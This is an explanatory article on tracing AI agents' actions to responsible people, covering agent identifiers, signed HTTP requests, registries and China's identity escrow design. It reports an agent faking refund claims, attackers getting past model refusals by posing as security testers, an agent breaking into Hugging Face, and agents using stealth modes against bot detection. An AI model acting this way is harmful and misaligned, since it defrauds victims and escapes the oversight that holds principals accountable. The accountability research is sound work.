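# Agent identifiers and attribution: tracing AI agents' actions to accountable people

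## The problem of tracing an AI agent's acts to a person

In AI governance, attribution means establishing which AI agent did something and which person or organisation is responsible for that agent. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, making payments or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. The law does not treat agents as persons, so a court cannot fine or imprison them. When an agent causes harm, someone has to find the person or company accountable for the harm. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed several ways to make this easier, including agent identifiers, signed messages and public registries.

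Suppose an online shop that sells bed linen pays out sixty refunds in a month. Each claim comes from a different customer account and includes a message and a photograph of a torn sheet. The shop then discovers that the sheets are fine, and that a single agent opened the accounts, wrote the messages and generated the photographs. Its evidence is the messages, the account names and the network addresses the claims came from, but every address belongs to an ordinary household whose residents have never heard of the shop.

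Both halves of this story have real counterparts. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg* (2026) describes a linen company that received photographs of torn sheets, one of which still carried an AI watermark. The company asked the customer to show the damage on a video call and never heard back. The case doesn't show that an agent sent the claim, since a person with an image generator could have done it. The use of bots to open accounts is better documented. According to Fingerprint's *6 takeaways from Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Report for fraud and risk teams* (2026), a Russian-speaking fraudster used bots to open accounts on marketplaces and exchanges, and routed their traffic through home internet connections so that each looked like a separate, genuine user. Fingerprint has an interest in promoting device identification as the remedy.

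### Who holds which evidence

An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. In the linen case, the principal is whoever set the agent to work collecting refunds. A model provider, the company that hosts the agent's AI model, usually stands between the two. Each time the agent works out what to do next, it sends a request to the provider's computers, and the provider can log that request against a customer account.

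Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, describe how the evidence is then split between the victim and the provider. The victim can see what the agent did but not the account behind it, while the provider can see the account and the text going in and out of the model but not what the agent then did with that text in the outside world. The record that would solve the linen case therefore probably exists in a company's logs, but the shop cannot tell which company. When an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, the break-in could be attributed only after the two companies connected their separate investigations.

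Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that human fraudsters are hard to trace too, and that existing methods are good enough for a single incident. Investigators can combine platform records, court orders and money trails, such as the one left by the linen shop's refunds. The authors worry about volume, because each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, while agents can produce incidents at machine speed. Their evidence is an analogy with reports of software vulnerabilities, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. The US standards agency NIST, which catalogues them, fell so far behind that it began to triage. A similar backlog in agent cases is therefore plausible, though nobody has yet counted one.

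Even a log that identifies an agent may not identify the person or organization it acted for. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical network intrusion in which the logs show an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent", followed by a build number. Anthropic makes Claude, but any customer could have given the instructions, so the name does not show that Anthropic ordered the intrusion.

### Authentication, authorization and attribution

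Authentication, authorization and attribution are often confused. Authentication establishes who is at the other end of a connection, for example that a request comes from agent 4471, or at least from someone holding its key. Authorization determines what that party may do, such as spend up to £200 of Ms Rao's money on train tickets. Attribution determines who answers for the result, whether that is Ms Rao, her employer or somebody who hijacked the agent.

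If no one recorded who runs agent 4471, a shop may recognise the agent on every visit and still not know whom to contact or sue when a payment bounces. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that a bare identifier establishes only that an agent took part in something. It proposes a registration that ties the agent to an identified legal person and to the documents that define the agent's authority.

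Most technical schemes for answering these questions rely on signatures. A program generates a pair of long numbers, called keys, and the owner keeps one secret and publishes the other. Software combines the secret key with a message to produce a short code, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the message and the key. If someone alters one character of the message, the check fails. Without the secret key, nobody can in practice produce a signature that passes. A successful check proves that a holder of the secret key signed that exact message, but it doesn't show who the holder is.

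Credentials can link an agent to a named person or organisation. An issuer, such as a bank or a government office, verifies a fact about an agent or its principal, then signs a statement such as "the holder of this public key is an agent of Rao Travel Ltd" with the issuer's own secret key. When the agent presents the credential to a shop, the shop checks the issuer's signature. It then asks the agent to sign a fresh random number, which shows that the agent holds the matching secret key and has not copied somebody else's credential. The shop still relies on the issuer to have checked properly and on Rao Travel to have kept that secret key safe.

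### Why attribution matters to the dispute over refusal

The need to trace agents' acts to people depends partly on how the agents behave. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that agents in high-stakes settings should refuse illegal commands from their principals. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and obey the law only when breaking it would do their principals more harm than good.

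Some people who think an agent should simply serve its principal's intent see no need for it to refuse illegal requests. On this view, the law can treat agents like other tools and punish principals after the fact, just as the police look for the driver of a getaway car. They also think principals who expect punishment will want agents that stay within the law.

That answer works only where someone can find the principal. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that liability would give even an AI henchman a reason to avoid wrongs, "especially those that are easily detectable and attributable". By the same logic, it would have no reason to avoid untraceable ones. They also expect henchmen to be good at staying untraceable, since these agents could work across borders, use software that hides identity, and have their memories erased.

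Attribution is still needed when models are designed to refuse harmful requests. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) argues that no preventive system catches everything, and that whatever gets through must be traced afterwards. For example, the security firm Straiker uncovered a campaign against banks in Latin America in which attackers got past the models' restrictions by posing as authorised security testers, according to Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks*. Where the models still refused, the attackers reportedly switched to attack code they had written beforehand. Straiker's account has not been independently confirmed for all the alleged targets.

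### The chain from harm to penalty

Ex post enforcement, meaning investigation, lawsuits and punishment after an illegal act, requires five things to happen in order:

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. Someone ties the harmful act to a particular agent.
3. Someone ties that agent to its principal.
4. The principal turns out to be within reach of the law, with a body or assets in a place whose courts can act.
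5. A court or regulator imposes a penalty.

Tracing can fail at any step. The linen company noticed the fake photograph because the forgery was crude, and a better one might have earned a refund. Tying an act to an agent is hard when sixty accounts come from sixty households. The principal may live in a country that will not cooperate, or may have used a straw principal, a real person or company registered in place of the one giving the orders.

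An organisation may be unable to tie its own agents to principals even when it wants to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "principal attribution failure" and gives three causes. Several people may share the account through which the agent acts. The agent may serve many people while the organisation keeps no record of who requested each task. Or the organisation's identity systems may never have linked its agents to accountable owners. The paper treats all three as lapses that mature standards can already fix. That is reasonable for a company auditing its own agents, but much less reassuring when the principal is hiding. In the Latin American case, Anthropic reportedly revoked the access credential the attackers were using, but the credential had been compromised, so the account may not have been theirs.

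One weak step in the chain can greatly raise the penalty needed to deter misconduct. Suppose a fraud brings in £10,000, and each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, given that the steps before it succeeded. All five then succeed about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so a principal who cares only about money will find the fraud unprofitable if the penalty exceeds roughly £30,500. If the success rate for tying the act to an agent falls to 10% while the others stay the same, all five steps succeed only about 4% of the time, and the penalty must exceed roughly £244,000 to deter the same fraud. Many principals could not pay that, and raising a fine beyond what they can pay adds no deterrence. These figures are invented, but because the probabilities multiply, improving one step can do little while another remains weak.

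### Where the idea came from

Much of the vocabulary comes from three papers by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and various co-authors. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggested identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways for outsiders to see what agents are doing. An identifier could be as simple as a line of text in each request an agent sends to a website. It might also carry an "agent card" describing the underlying system, the particular agent, and the people and companies involved. A regulator who received complaints about a financial scam could match the identifier on the transactions to its card, then ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

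Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) developed the idea of agent IDs in more detail in *IDs for AI Systems*. They attached the ID to an instance, roughly one user's running session, because two sessions with the same model can serve different people and behave differently. Their main example is a scam-call operation in which one agent creates several others to make the calls. The telephone company stores each caller's ID with the call record, and each ID links back to the agent that created the caller. Police follow these links to the companies running the agents, and from there to the user.

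According to the paper, police could already trace network addresses through internet providers, so in this case IDs might only save time. A scammer could also avoid IDs by choosing a company that doesn't issue them or by running the agents privately, unless telephone companies refused service to callers without one. If IDs were easy to forge, investigators who relied on them could accuse innocent people, so the paper recommends against treating IDs as sole or conclusive evidence.

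*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) then separated three functions that the earlier work had partly combined. Identity binding verifies a legal person's identity and links it to an agent or its actions, much as a licence plate and a vehicle register link a car to a driver. An intermediary could keep the person's name from the public and release it for legal action, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Certification attaches checkable claims to an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without human approval. An agent ID is a unique identifier for one instance of an agent, to which the bindings and certificates can be attached.

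Of agent IDs, certification and identity binding, only identity binding leads to someone a court can punish. An agent ID by itself can show that the same agent visited twelve shops, but not who is responsible for the agent. Network addresses can't reliably show even that the agent was the same, because they change and several users may share one. Certification is only as reliable as the certifier. The paper gives the example of TRUSTe, a firm that certified websites' privacy policies and often checked nothing. One study cited in the paper found that sites with the firm's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Identity binding also has drawbacks, since people who lose anonymity may be less willing to report wrongdoing or voice unusual ideas. According to the paper, it may not be warranted for every use of agents.

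The same paper compares training an agent to behave well with training drivers, and systems such as identity binding with traffic lights and speed cameras. A road network would normally have both driver training and traffic controls, so the comparison implies that refusal and attribution are complements.

By November 2025, researchers had proposed verifiable digital identities for agents, identifiers for single instances, and user permission systems with auditable logs. In the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report*, published that month, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) judged all of these to be at an early stage. They considered it too soon to say whether the proposals would work at scale, given their cost, the difficulty of fitting them into existing systems and how easily people might tamper with them. More detailed designs have followed. *Accountable yet Anonymous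 AI Agents*, which concerns a national agent-identity layer in China, requires two independently verifiable links, one from each action to an agent and one from the agent to its principal.

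## Signed requests that tie an action to an agent

An agent usually acts on the web by sending a request in HTTP, the format browsers and websites use to exchange messages. A request has a method (GET to fetch a page, POST to submit something), an address, labelled lines called headers, and sometimes a body, such as the contents of an order form.

Many websites judge where a request came from by its network address and its User-Agent header, a line in which the sender names its software. Both are poor evidence, because a sender can put any name in the header, and an address on a rented cloud computer points to the cloud company, which has many customers. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) also dismiss shared passwords, because an agent that visits the whole web would have to give its password to every site.

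RFC 9421, the HTTP Message Signatures standard, describes how to sign chosen parts of a request. It doesn't specify which parts to sign or how a website finds an unfamiliar visitor's public key. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group called Web Bot Auth to settle those points for agents and other automated visitors.

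The group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, limits the work to websites that mainly serve people. It excludes interfaces built for programs, traffic between agents, and any check on the person an agent is serving. The IETF approved the charter in October 2025 and asked for finished specifications by April 2026 and operational guidance by August. The group missed both dates. Its main specification, by Meunier of the web security company Cloudflare and Major of Google, became a working-group draft only in September 2026. Meunier and Major intend it to become a standard, but they offered their June version only for information. The draft lapses on 5 March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it, and the details may still change.

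Cloudflare already accepted signatures as one way to recognise bots when it published *The age of agents*, and OpenAI signs the requests its ChatGPT Agent makes.

### Signing and checking one order

Suppose Ms Rao asks an assistant run by Errand, an invented company, to order two linen sheets from an online shop for £90. The steps below follow the September draft and add two optional protections, a digest of the order and a one-time number.

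1. Errand generates a key pair. It keeps the secret key and publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed address on Errand's own website. Software computes an ID for each key from the key itself.
2. The agent writes the order. Its software computes a digest of the body, a short code that changes if any character of the order changes, and puts the digest in a header.
3. The software lists the parts of the request that the signature will cover: the method, the shop's full address for placing orders, the digest, and the address of Errand's directory. It adds the time of signing (10:00:00), an expiry time (10:01:00), the key's ID, a label marking this as a Web Bot Auth signature, and a long random number for use only once, called a nonce.
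4. The software signs all of this with the secret key and sends the order with the signature and the list attached.
5. The shop reads the directory's address, fetches the directory if it has no recent copy, and picks out the key with the matching ID. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it actually received and checks the signature against the public key.
6. The shop checks that the time is before 10:01:00, that it has not seen the nonce before, and that the digest matches the body. It then accepts the order.

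If an attacker who controls a server between the agent and the shop changes the order from two sheets to twenty, the digest the shop computes from the altered body won't match the one in the header. If the attacker also replaces the digest in the header, the signature check fails, because the signature covers the digest.

The attacker might instead copy the order unaltered and send it again. A copy sent at 10:00:30 fails because the shop has already recorded the nonce, and one sent at 10:05 fails because the signature has expired. The shop needs to store each nonce only until the request expires, so a short window keeps the list small. If the window is too short, though, legitimate orders can fail because the two computers' clocks differ.

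The draft requires much less than this. An agent complies if it signs the shop's domain name, the directory's address, the times, the key ID and the label. That signature is valid for any request to that shop until it expires, and Meunier and Major recommend an expiry limit of 24 hours. Someone who captured the signature while the agent was looking at towels could attach it to an order for twenty sheets, and the order would pass verification. Meunier and Major left the digest of the request body optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and requiring one would force agents to hold each outgoing body in memory before sending it. In June, they still recommended a nonce of 64 random bytes. The September draft leaves nonces to RFC 9421 and adds no requirement.

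The minimum is therefore enough to recognise a visitor but not to prove an order. A shop that wants proof can refuse a request and reply with a list of the parts it wants signed, including a nonce. The shop must also record the nonces it receives, because otherwise they don't stop replays.

### What a valid signature proves

The checks tie the order to a key, not to a person. Errand's key could have been stolen, and even a genuine signature doesn't reveal which legal person controls the domain. A fraudster can buy a domain, publish a key there and sign every fraudulent request correctly, then buy another domain when shops block the first. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest senders who want websites to recognise them.

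A valid signature also doesn't prove what Ms Rao wanted. If she asked for two sheets and the agent ordered twenty by mistake, the order for twenty still has a valid signature. The shop could use that signature to answer a claim by Errand that the order never came from its systems. Showing what Ms Rao asked for would require her instructions, which Errand has and the shop does not. When a request passes through several agents, each can add its own signature without proving that the one before had authorised it.

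The signature may not identify a single agent. Meunier and Major propose that the company providing a bot should own the signing key. If Errand runs a million assistants on one key, the shop can tell only that one of the million placed the order. This matters most for services that act for the public. *The age of agents* distinguishes bots that work for a single company from "signed agents", which work for whichever user gives them a task. When a bot works for a single company, that company is probably both the key's owner and the principal. Errand's assistant works for the public, so its key leads to Errand rather than to the principal, Ms Rao.

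Errand could close much of this gap by adding a random session number to the headers it signs. The draft allows agents to sign extra headers, though it defines none for this purpose. The number would mean nothing to the shop, but Errand could match it to Ms Rao's account. Without it, Errand would have to search its logs for an order with the right time and contents, which is easy enough for one order but harder for a thousand similar ones.

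### How finely to sign, and the cost to privacy

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, the paper on China's national identity system, introduces the term "accountability surface" for the set of actions that leave a verified, retained record tying them to an agent. Designers choose how large this set is. If Ms Rao's agent connects to the shop, browses, places the order and then writes to customer support about delivery, the set could include all of these actions or only some.

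| How often the agent signs | What it signs | What the shop can show later |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Nothing | An order arrived from some network address |
| Per session | A proof of identity on connecting | This agent opened the session in which the order arrived |
| Per call | Each request that needs accountability, such as the order | This agent placed this order |
| Per message | Every message within the session as well | This agent also wrote this sentence to customer support |

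A signature made only once, at the start of a session, does not show who placed an order later in that session. After the first check, a website typically gives the visitor a cookie so that it does not have to prove its identity again. Meunier and Major expect busy sites to do this to save computing time, and they warn that a thief can reuse the cookie. If someone stole the cookie and placed the order, the shop's records would attribute the order to Ms Rao's agent.

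Signing each call also lets a service shut an agent out quickly. If the service checks the agent's credential on every call, the agent's next call fails once the credential is cancelled. With only one check per session, the agent could continue until the session ended.

The more requests an agent signs, the easier it is to track its user. A service can link all the calls it receives that carry the same agent identifier. If Ms Rao's agent signs only its orders, the shop can assemble her order history, which it probably has anyway. If the agent signs everything, the shop can also assemble a record of what she looked at and decided not to buy. China's system requires proof for each call, but only at services that demand accountability. Other services may accept calls without proof.

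How much a signature reveals also depends on how many people share the key. A million customers share Errand's single key, so a signature reveals little about Ms Rao and is weak evidence of which agent acted. A separate key for each agent would give the shop much better evidence, but shops could then track her from site to site by comparing records. Partly for this reason, the June version of the draft prohibited keys tied to a specific human. The September version drops the prohibition and explains the risk instead. A session number that changes with every visit seems better than either extreme, because Errand could link the visits but shops could not. It works only if Errand keeps its logs and responds to investigators.

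Other proposals balance privacy and traceability differently. Pauly (2026) asked the IETF's HTTP group in February to consider adopting a draft for sending the public key with the request. Its options range from a pseudonymous key, which lets a shop recognise a returning visitor without knowing their name, to keys backed by certificates. Another IETF draft, Anonymous Bot Authentication, would let a website separate wanted from unwanted traffic without tying a request to a particular sender. That would protect Ms Rao well, but it would give an investigator no information about who sent a request.

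### What the shop must keep

A signature that the shop checks and then discards is worthless in a dispute. If Ms Rao contests the charge six months after the order and Errand denies that its agent placed it, a log entry reading "signature valid" is only the shop's word. For an outsider to repeat the check, the shop must have kept the signature, the list of signed parts, the exact value of each part, and the full body, since nobody can recover an order from its digest. A database entry for "2 × linen sheet" is not enough, because the check fails if even one character differs from what was signed.

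The shop also needs the public key, which may be gone by then. Meunier and Major advise companies to replace their keys and remove expired ones from the directory, so the shop must save a copy of the directory when the order arrives. Even that copy is weak evidence, because a dishonest shop could generate its own key pair, forge an order from Errand, and write a fake directory containing the matching public key.

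The draft recommends that directories carry signatures, but these are made with the keys listed in the directory, so the forger could add them too. The shop can tell that a directory belongs to Errand because it fetches it over a secure connection to Errand's website, but it can't replay that connection for a court. An independent archive of dated key directories would solve the problem. A list that gives only a directory's address, as Cloudflare's public entry for one of its own bots does, would not preserve an old key.

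The sender chooses the signing time, so the shop should also record when the request arrived and when it last refreshed its copy of the directory. These times matter if Errand says a thief had the key. The draft provides no way to revoke a key except by removing it from the directory, and a shop may keep accepting the removed key until its saved copy expires.

Many shops will leave signature checks to a proxy, a company that receives their traffic first and filters it. The proxy can tell the shop that a signature passed, but Meunier and Major caution that this message doesn't replace the original signature. The shop should ask for the original headers and make sure that the proxy hasn't rewritten any signed part, since a rewritten part would make the stored request fail the check.

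The company running the agent needs its own records, and it has more opportunity to alter them. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Identifier Chain*, proposes a signed record for each action. The record would identify the agent, its owner, the request, the action and the policy decision that allowed it. It would also contain a hash of the agent's previous record. If someone deletes or edits a record, the hash in the next one no longer matches, and an auditor should treat the mismatch as evidence of forgery or omission.

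A company that controls the whole log and the signing key could still rebuild every record after the one it changed, so the method needs someone outside the company to hold a recent hash. Hood's draft was an individual proposal due to expire on 3 December 2026. Jai Dargan, who runs the identity-security firm Hydden, similarly argues in Stojan's (2026) article *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* that a log survives tampering only if its entries can't be changed and the agent can't reach the log.

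### How much agent traffic is signed

The available figures suggest that very little agent traffic carries verified identification. The most direct figure comes from Arkose Labs, which sells tools for managing bots and agents. According to Stojan, in an article VentureBeat published as contributor content, Arkose reported that 97.7% of the agent sessions it judged legitimate in the third quarter of 2026 carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. Arkose judged 77.4% of all agent sessions legitimate, so legitimate sessions with verified disclosure made up about 1.8% of the agent sessions it saw.

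The signed share may be even lower. Arkose Labs says agents can disclose themselves through published address ranges as well as signed headers, so some of the 1.8% may have been verified by address. The figure also depends on Arkose's own judgement of which sessions were legitimate, and the company has a commercial reason to highlight the number of agents that don't identify themselves, because it sells a product for sorting them.

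Independent researchers found a similar pattern when they counted products instead of sessions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined the documentation of 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests under RFC 9421. It found no documentation that 21 of the agents disclosed by default that they were AI. Six explicitly used Chrome-like browser names and home or local network addresses, which make their visits look like a person's.

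In January and February 2026, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues directed six web agents to test sites they had built and recorded the traffic. Their paper, *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), lists signature headers as a trait specific to ChatGPT Agent. Several of the other agents offered stealth modes for getting past bot detection. ChatGPT Agent accounts for all the signing in both this study and the Index. Both cover early 2026, so neither can show whether signing has spread since, but Arkose's later figure suggests that it hadn't spread far by the autumn.

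### Who gains from signing

Companies with honest agents have good reasons to sign their requests. Websites can still recognise an agent after its network address or key changes, because the directory's address stays the same. A small company doesn't have to buy its own block of network addresses. A company that signs all its requests can also disown any that someone else sends in its name. Signing also lets websites set limits for each sender and admit the agents they want.

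Signing can put some senders at a disadvantage, however. Cloudflare blocks AI training crawlers by default on new domains, according to its *Content Independence Day, one year on*, and a crawler that signs its requests is easier to block or bill. Cloudflare also has unusual influence over how signing develops. Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7% of websites used its services in May 2026, and one of its engineers is an author of the draft. If a few such companies decide which signatures to accept, a new developer may need their approval to reach much of the web. The working group's charter calls for avoiding such bottlenecks and considering the effect on the web's openness.

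It is also unclear how much access a signature currently gives an agent. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, Turnstile, Cloudflare's alternative to picture puzzles, left ChatGPT Agent waiting indefinitely. Two unsigned agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence when running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model. The researchers suspect that something in ChatGPT Agent's headers held up the check, but they do not blame the signature itself. They also tested the defences mostly as supplied, and a site owner who wanted signed agents might have configured them differently. Still, these results give operators little reason to start signing.

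A fraudster has no reason to sign requests. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) points out that signing is voluntary and that malicious operators can decline to identify themselves. They are also unlikely to face much of a penalty for declining. In the paper's tests, Cloudflare's bot detection blocked only one of seven browsing agents.

A service that only programs use might be able to require signatures by refusing every unsigned request, much as Chan and colleagues imagined telephone companies refusing calls without an ID. A shop can't do this, because its human customers' browsers don't sign requests either. Meunier and Major therefore warn that a missing signature doesn't show whether the sender is a person, an honest agent or a thief. The agent in the linen case could open all sixty accounts with unsigned requests, and each request would look as if it came from a person's browser.

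## Registries that tie an agent to a legal person

When Ms Rao's assistant ordered her sheets, the shop could use the signature to identify Errand, the company that ran the assistant, but only Errand's records linked the order to her. If she had run an agent on her own laptop, the shop could not have identified her from the signature alone, because a newly generated key pair isn't tied to a name. A registry makes such signatures traceable by recording which person or company is responsible for each key.

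### How a registry binds a key to a person

Before linking an agent to a legal person, a registry has to verify the applicant's identity, which it can do by comparing a person's face with official records or looking up a company in a business register. It also needs proof that the agent holds the secret key matching the public key on the application, and the applicant's agreement to answer for the agent.

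Skipping any of these checks can cause problems later. If the registry doesn't test whether the registrant controls the key, someone could register the public key of another person's agent, and the same actions would be linked to two people. If it doesn't ask for consent, a fraudster with a copy of Ms Rao's identity card could name her as the principal of an agent she has never seen. After the checks, the registry stores the link between agent and person and usually gives the agent a credential to present to shops. The registry also needs a way to cancel credentials, because keys get stolen and agents change hands.

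Registries differ most in who can look up the link. Suppose Ms Rao's own agent orders from the linen shop and the payment turns out to be fraudulent:

| Design | What the shop sees | Who can learn her name | What the shop does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open disclosure | Her name | Anyone the agent deals with | Writes to her or sues her |
| Licence plate | A pseudonym | Anyone whose request the registry accepts | Asks the registry |
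| Escrow | Proof that a verified person exists | A legal authority following due process | Reports the fraud and waits |

### Open disclosure

Under open disclosure, the agent presents a credential that names its principal, or anyone can search the registry. This is the best design for victims, who can act without anyone's permission. It also lets shops refuse people who have cheated them before and lets honest principals build a reputation.

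Commercial identity products come close to this. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, the paper on China's national system, leading vendors treat "no anonymous agents" as a baseline and tie every agent to a verified human or organisation. The vendor's customer can see that link, but a shop dealing with the agent might not be able to. The paper relies on the vendors' own marketing, which is better evidence of what they sell than of what their customers do.

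An open registry can reuse infrastructure that websites already have. In October 2026 the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the .cn domain, and Alibaba Cloud launched a platform of this kind, according to IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026). Agents find each other through the domain name system, check each other's certificates and then open an encrypted channel. A transparency log makes registration records hard to alter. If outsiders can read that log, it could supply the dated record of public keys that the linen shop needed to prove which key was Errand's on the day of the order. IT168 does not explain whether a certificate names the person behind the agent.

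Open disclosure reveals little new about a company, since business registers already publish most of this information. But every shop, clinic and job site that Ms Rao's agent visited would learn her name, including many that would never have asked for it. The other two designs exist mainly to protect people like her from this exposure.

### A licence plate for agents

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the pseudonym design most clearly. Gillian Hadfield studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Dan Hendrycks and Leo Wu work at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. Their proposal came out of a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators, held on 8 and 9 August 2026.

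Ms Rao would register her agent with a third-party registry, which would tie the agent to her and issue a pairwise pseudonymous identifier (PPID). The shop would see the PPID, which, like a number plate to a passer-by, would reveal nothing about her. If something went wrong, the shop could ask the registry, which would know whose agent it was.

The comparison with number plates does not fit the usual meaning of "pairwise". In identity standards, the term usually describes a pseudonym that is different for each party that receives it, whereas a number plate is the same on every road. The shop might know Ms Rao's agent as 7F2 and an airline might know it as K90, so the two could not match their records. Hadfield and colleagues describe PPIDs only as unique identifiers, so it is unclear whether they intend a single identifier for each agent or a different one for each company. A single identifier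 would allow the same tracking as a separate signing key for each agent. If the identifiers were different, a shop that caught 7F2 cheating could not usefully warn anyone else.

The registry would also hold an agent profile. The standard contents would include:

- a "bill of materials" listing the models behind the agent, the tests they have been through and the company that provides the agent
- the identity of the principal
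- the scope of the agent's authority and who approved it
- extra fields for particular uses, such as a short account of what the agent is trying to do

The agent could let a counterparty query parts of this profile, and how much the counterparty checks would depend on the risk. A shop selling a £90 order of sheets might ignore identity or confirm only that a PPID exists. A bank asked to move a large sum could ask for proof of authority or the principal's name. Hadfield and colleagues compare this to needing identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash, and they suggest stricter checks for agents that open accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials.

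They would have a neutral third party hold the most sensitive data, including the link between a PPID and its principal, and release it only under due process of law after an agent had caused harm. This fits poorly with their statement that counterparties could trace an agent by sending the registry a request. If alleging fraud is enough to get the data, a shop could unmask any customer. If the shop needs a court order, the design becomes a form of escrow, and a £90 loss will rarely justify the legal costs.

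The proposal needs no new law or public body, because companies could build it from existing and planned standards. That makes it quick to start, but it leaves open who would check the registries. A registry that earns a fee for each registration has a reason to be lenient, as TRUSTe was when it certified websites' privacy policies. Counterparties may also skip the check, and a fraudster can still deal with those that do.

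Unlike cars, agents can also be copied, split or merged. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that can follow an agent through these changes, whether it lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue that a central registrar is poorly suited to programs that are so short-lived and easily copied. They propose that each agent derive an identifier from its own key, without a registrar, and attach a signed delegation from a human. Agents would no longer have to wait for a registrar to issue identifiers, but someone would still have to check who the human is. Ramil and colleagues rely on the human's existing digital identity for that.

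### Identity escrow in China's national system

In identity escrow, a third party holds a person's identity and reveals it only under set conditions. The national system described in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* splits this role between two government bodies so that neither can identify an agent's principal on its own. The Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry, runs a national service for proving identity online. The State Information Center, a public institution under the state planning agency, holds a majority stake in the joint venture that operates the agent side of the system.

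If Ms Rao used the system, her registration and a later trace would go as follows:

1. She opens the State Information Center's application, which passes her to the police ministry's identity service. The service checks her face and confirms that a live person is in front of the camera.
2. The ministry sends the center a confirmation that she is real, together with a reference number. It does not send her name. The number stays the same whenever she deals with the center, but any other organisation would receive a different one. The center issues her a digital identifier. She goes through this check once.
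3. She installs a piece of connecting software from the center on her own computer. Her agent generates a key pair and keeps the secret key. The center registers the public key and issues a credential that links it to her digital identifier. For each further agent she repeats only this step, without another face check.
4. CNNIC gives the agent a readable address, similar in form to an email address.
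5. When the agent places an order with a shop that demands proof, it uses the credential to generate a fresh proof for that order. The shop learns that a verified person stands behind the agent, but not who. It keeps the proof.
6. If the order turns out to be fraudulent, the shop reports it. A legal authority compels the State Information Center to give up the reference number for that agent. It then compels the police ministry to turn the number into a name.

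Companies follow a slightly different route, because the system checks them against the national register of organisations instead of against a face.

The reference number is the only thing that joins the two halves, and it appears in no credential:

| Who | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Police ministry | Reference number and name | Any record of the agent |
| State Information Center | Reference number, digital identifier, agent's key and address | The name |
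| CNNIC | Agent's address and public key | Any link to a person |
| Shop | Agent's address and the stored proofs | The reference number and the name |

The split protects against some threats. The center's database holds agents and the ministry's holds names, so a thief who copies only one of them, or a dishonest employee at either place, cannot match agents to names. A court order against a shop could not produce a customer's name from these records, because the shop never had it.

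The wronged linen shop cannot find out whom to sue, and can only ask the authorities to start a trace. The designers accept this openly, because any method that let a wronged shop identify a customer would also let a nosy one do so. They are less clear about which wrongs justify a trace. They argue that attribution is needed for fraud, injury and broken contracts, but they include civil disputes among their examples of how tracing powers might expand improperly. If tracing stays confined to serious crime, a customer whose agent breaks a contract is unlikely to be traced.

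Shops also lose the ability to ban a person, which they have under open disclosure. If the linen shop bans an agent, the agent's principal can register another, and the shop will not know that the same person has come back. The State Information Center can cut off all of one person's agents at once without revealing who that person is, but its procedures allow this only when an authorised government agency formally requests it.

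### Voluntary registration and an uncertain launch

When the designers described the system, no law required anyone to register an agent, and the system did not prohibit unregistered ones. The pressure to register would grow as more services demanded proof.

Other Chinese measures have since moved toward requiring identity codes for agents. A notice from the industry ministry calls for agents on phones, tablets and wearable devices to carry a unique identity code, according to IT之家's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理，规范终端与智能体适配*. The market regulator plans to make its identity-code standard mandatory when it judges the time right, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制* (2026). These measures concern codes under a separate national standard, and a requirement to carry a code is not necessarily a requirement to register with the police ministry.

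The designers scheduled the public launch for the third quarter of 2026. No announcement of the launch has been found, so it is unclear whether the system is in use. Their paper contains no operating data, but they promised figures on registrations, misuse and traces in a later version.

Several similar projects did start. By July, officials had issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents under the national standard, according to Lin and Zhang's *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (2026). In September, an identity network backed by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, began a trial in Xiamen after an earlier one in Beijing, according to 厦门日报's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026). In November, organisers of a forum at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen released a platform for registering agents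 and looking up their identities. 科技日报's *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (2026) does not name the platform's operator or mention the police ministry's service, so the platform may be unrelated to the system in the paper.

With so many schemes, an investigator may first have to find out which registry issued an identifier. National policy has not yet resolved this problem. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for standards on agent identifiers but does not specify how to authenticate an agent, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*.

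### Straw principals

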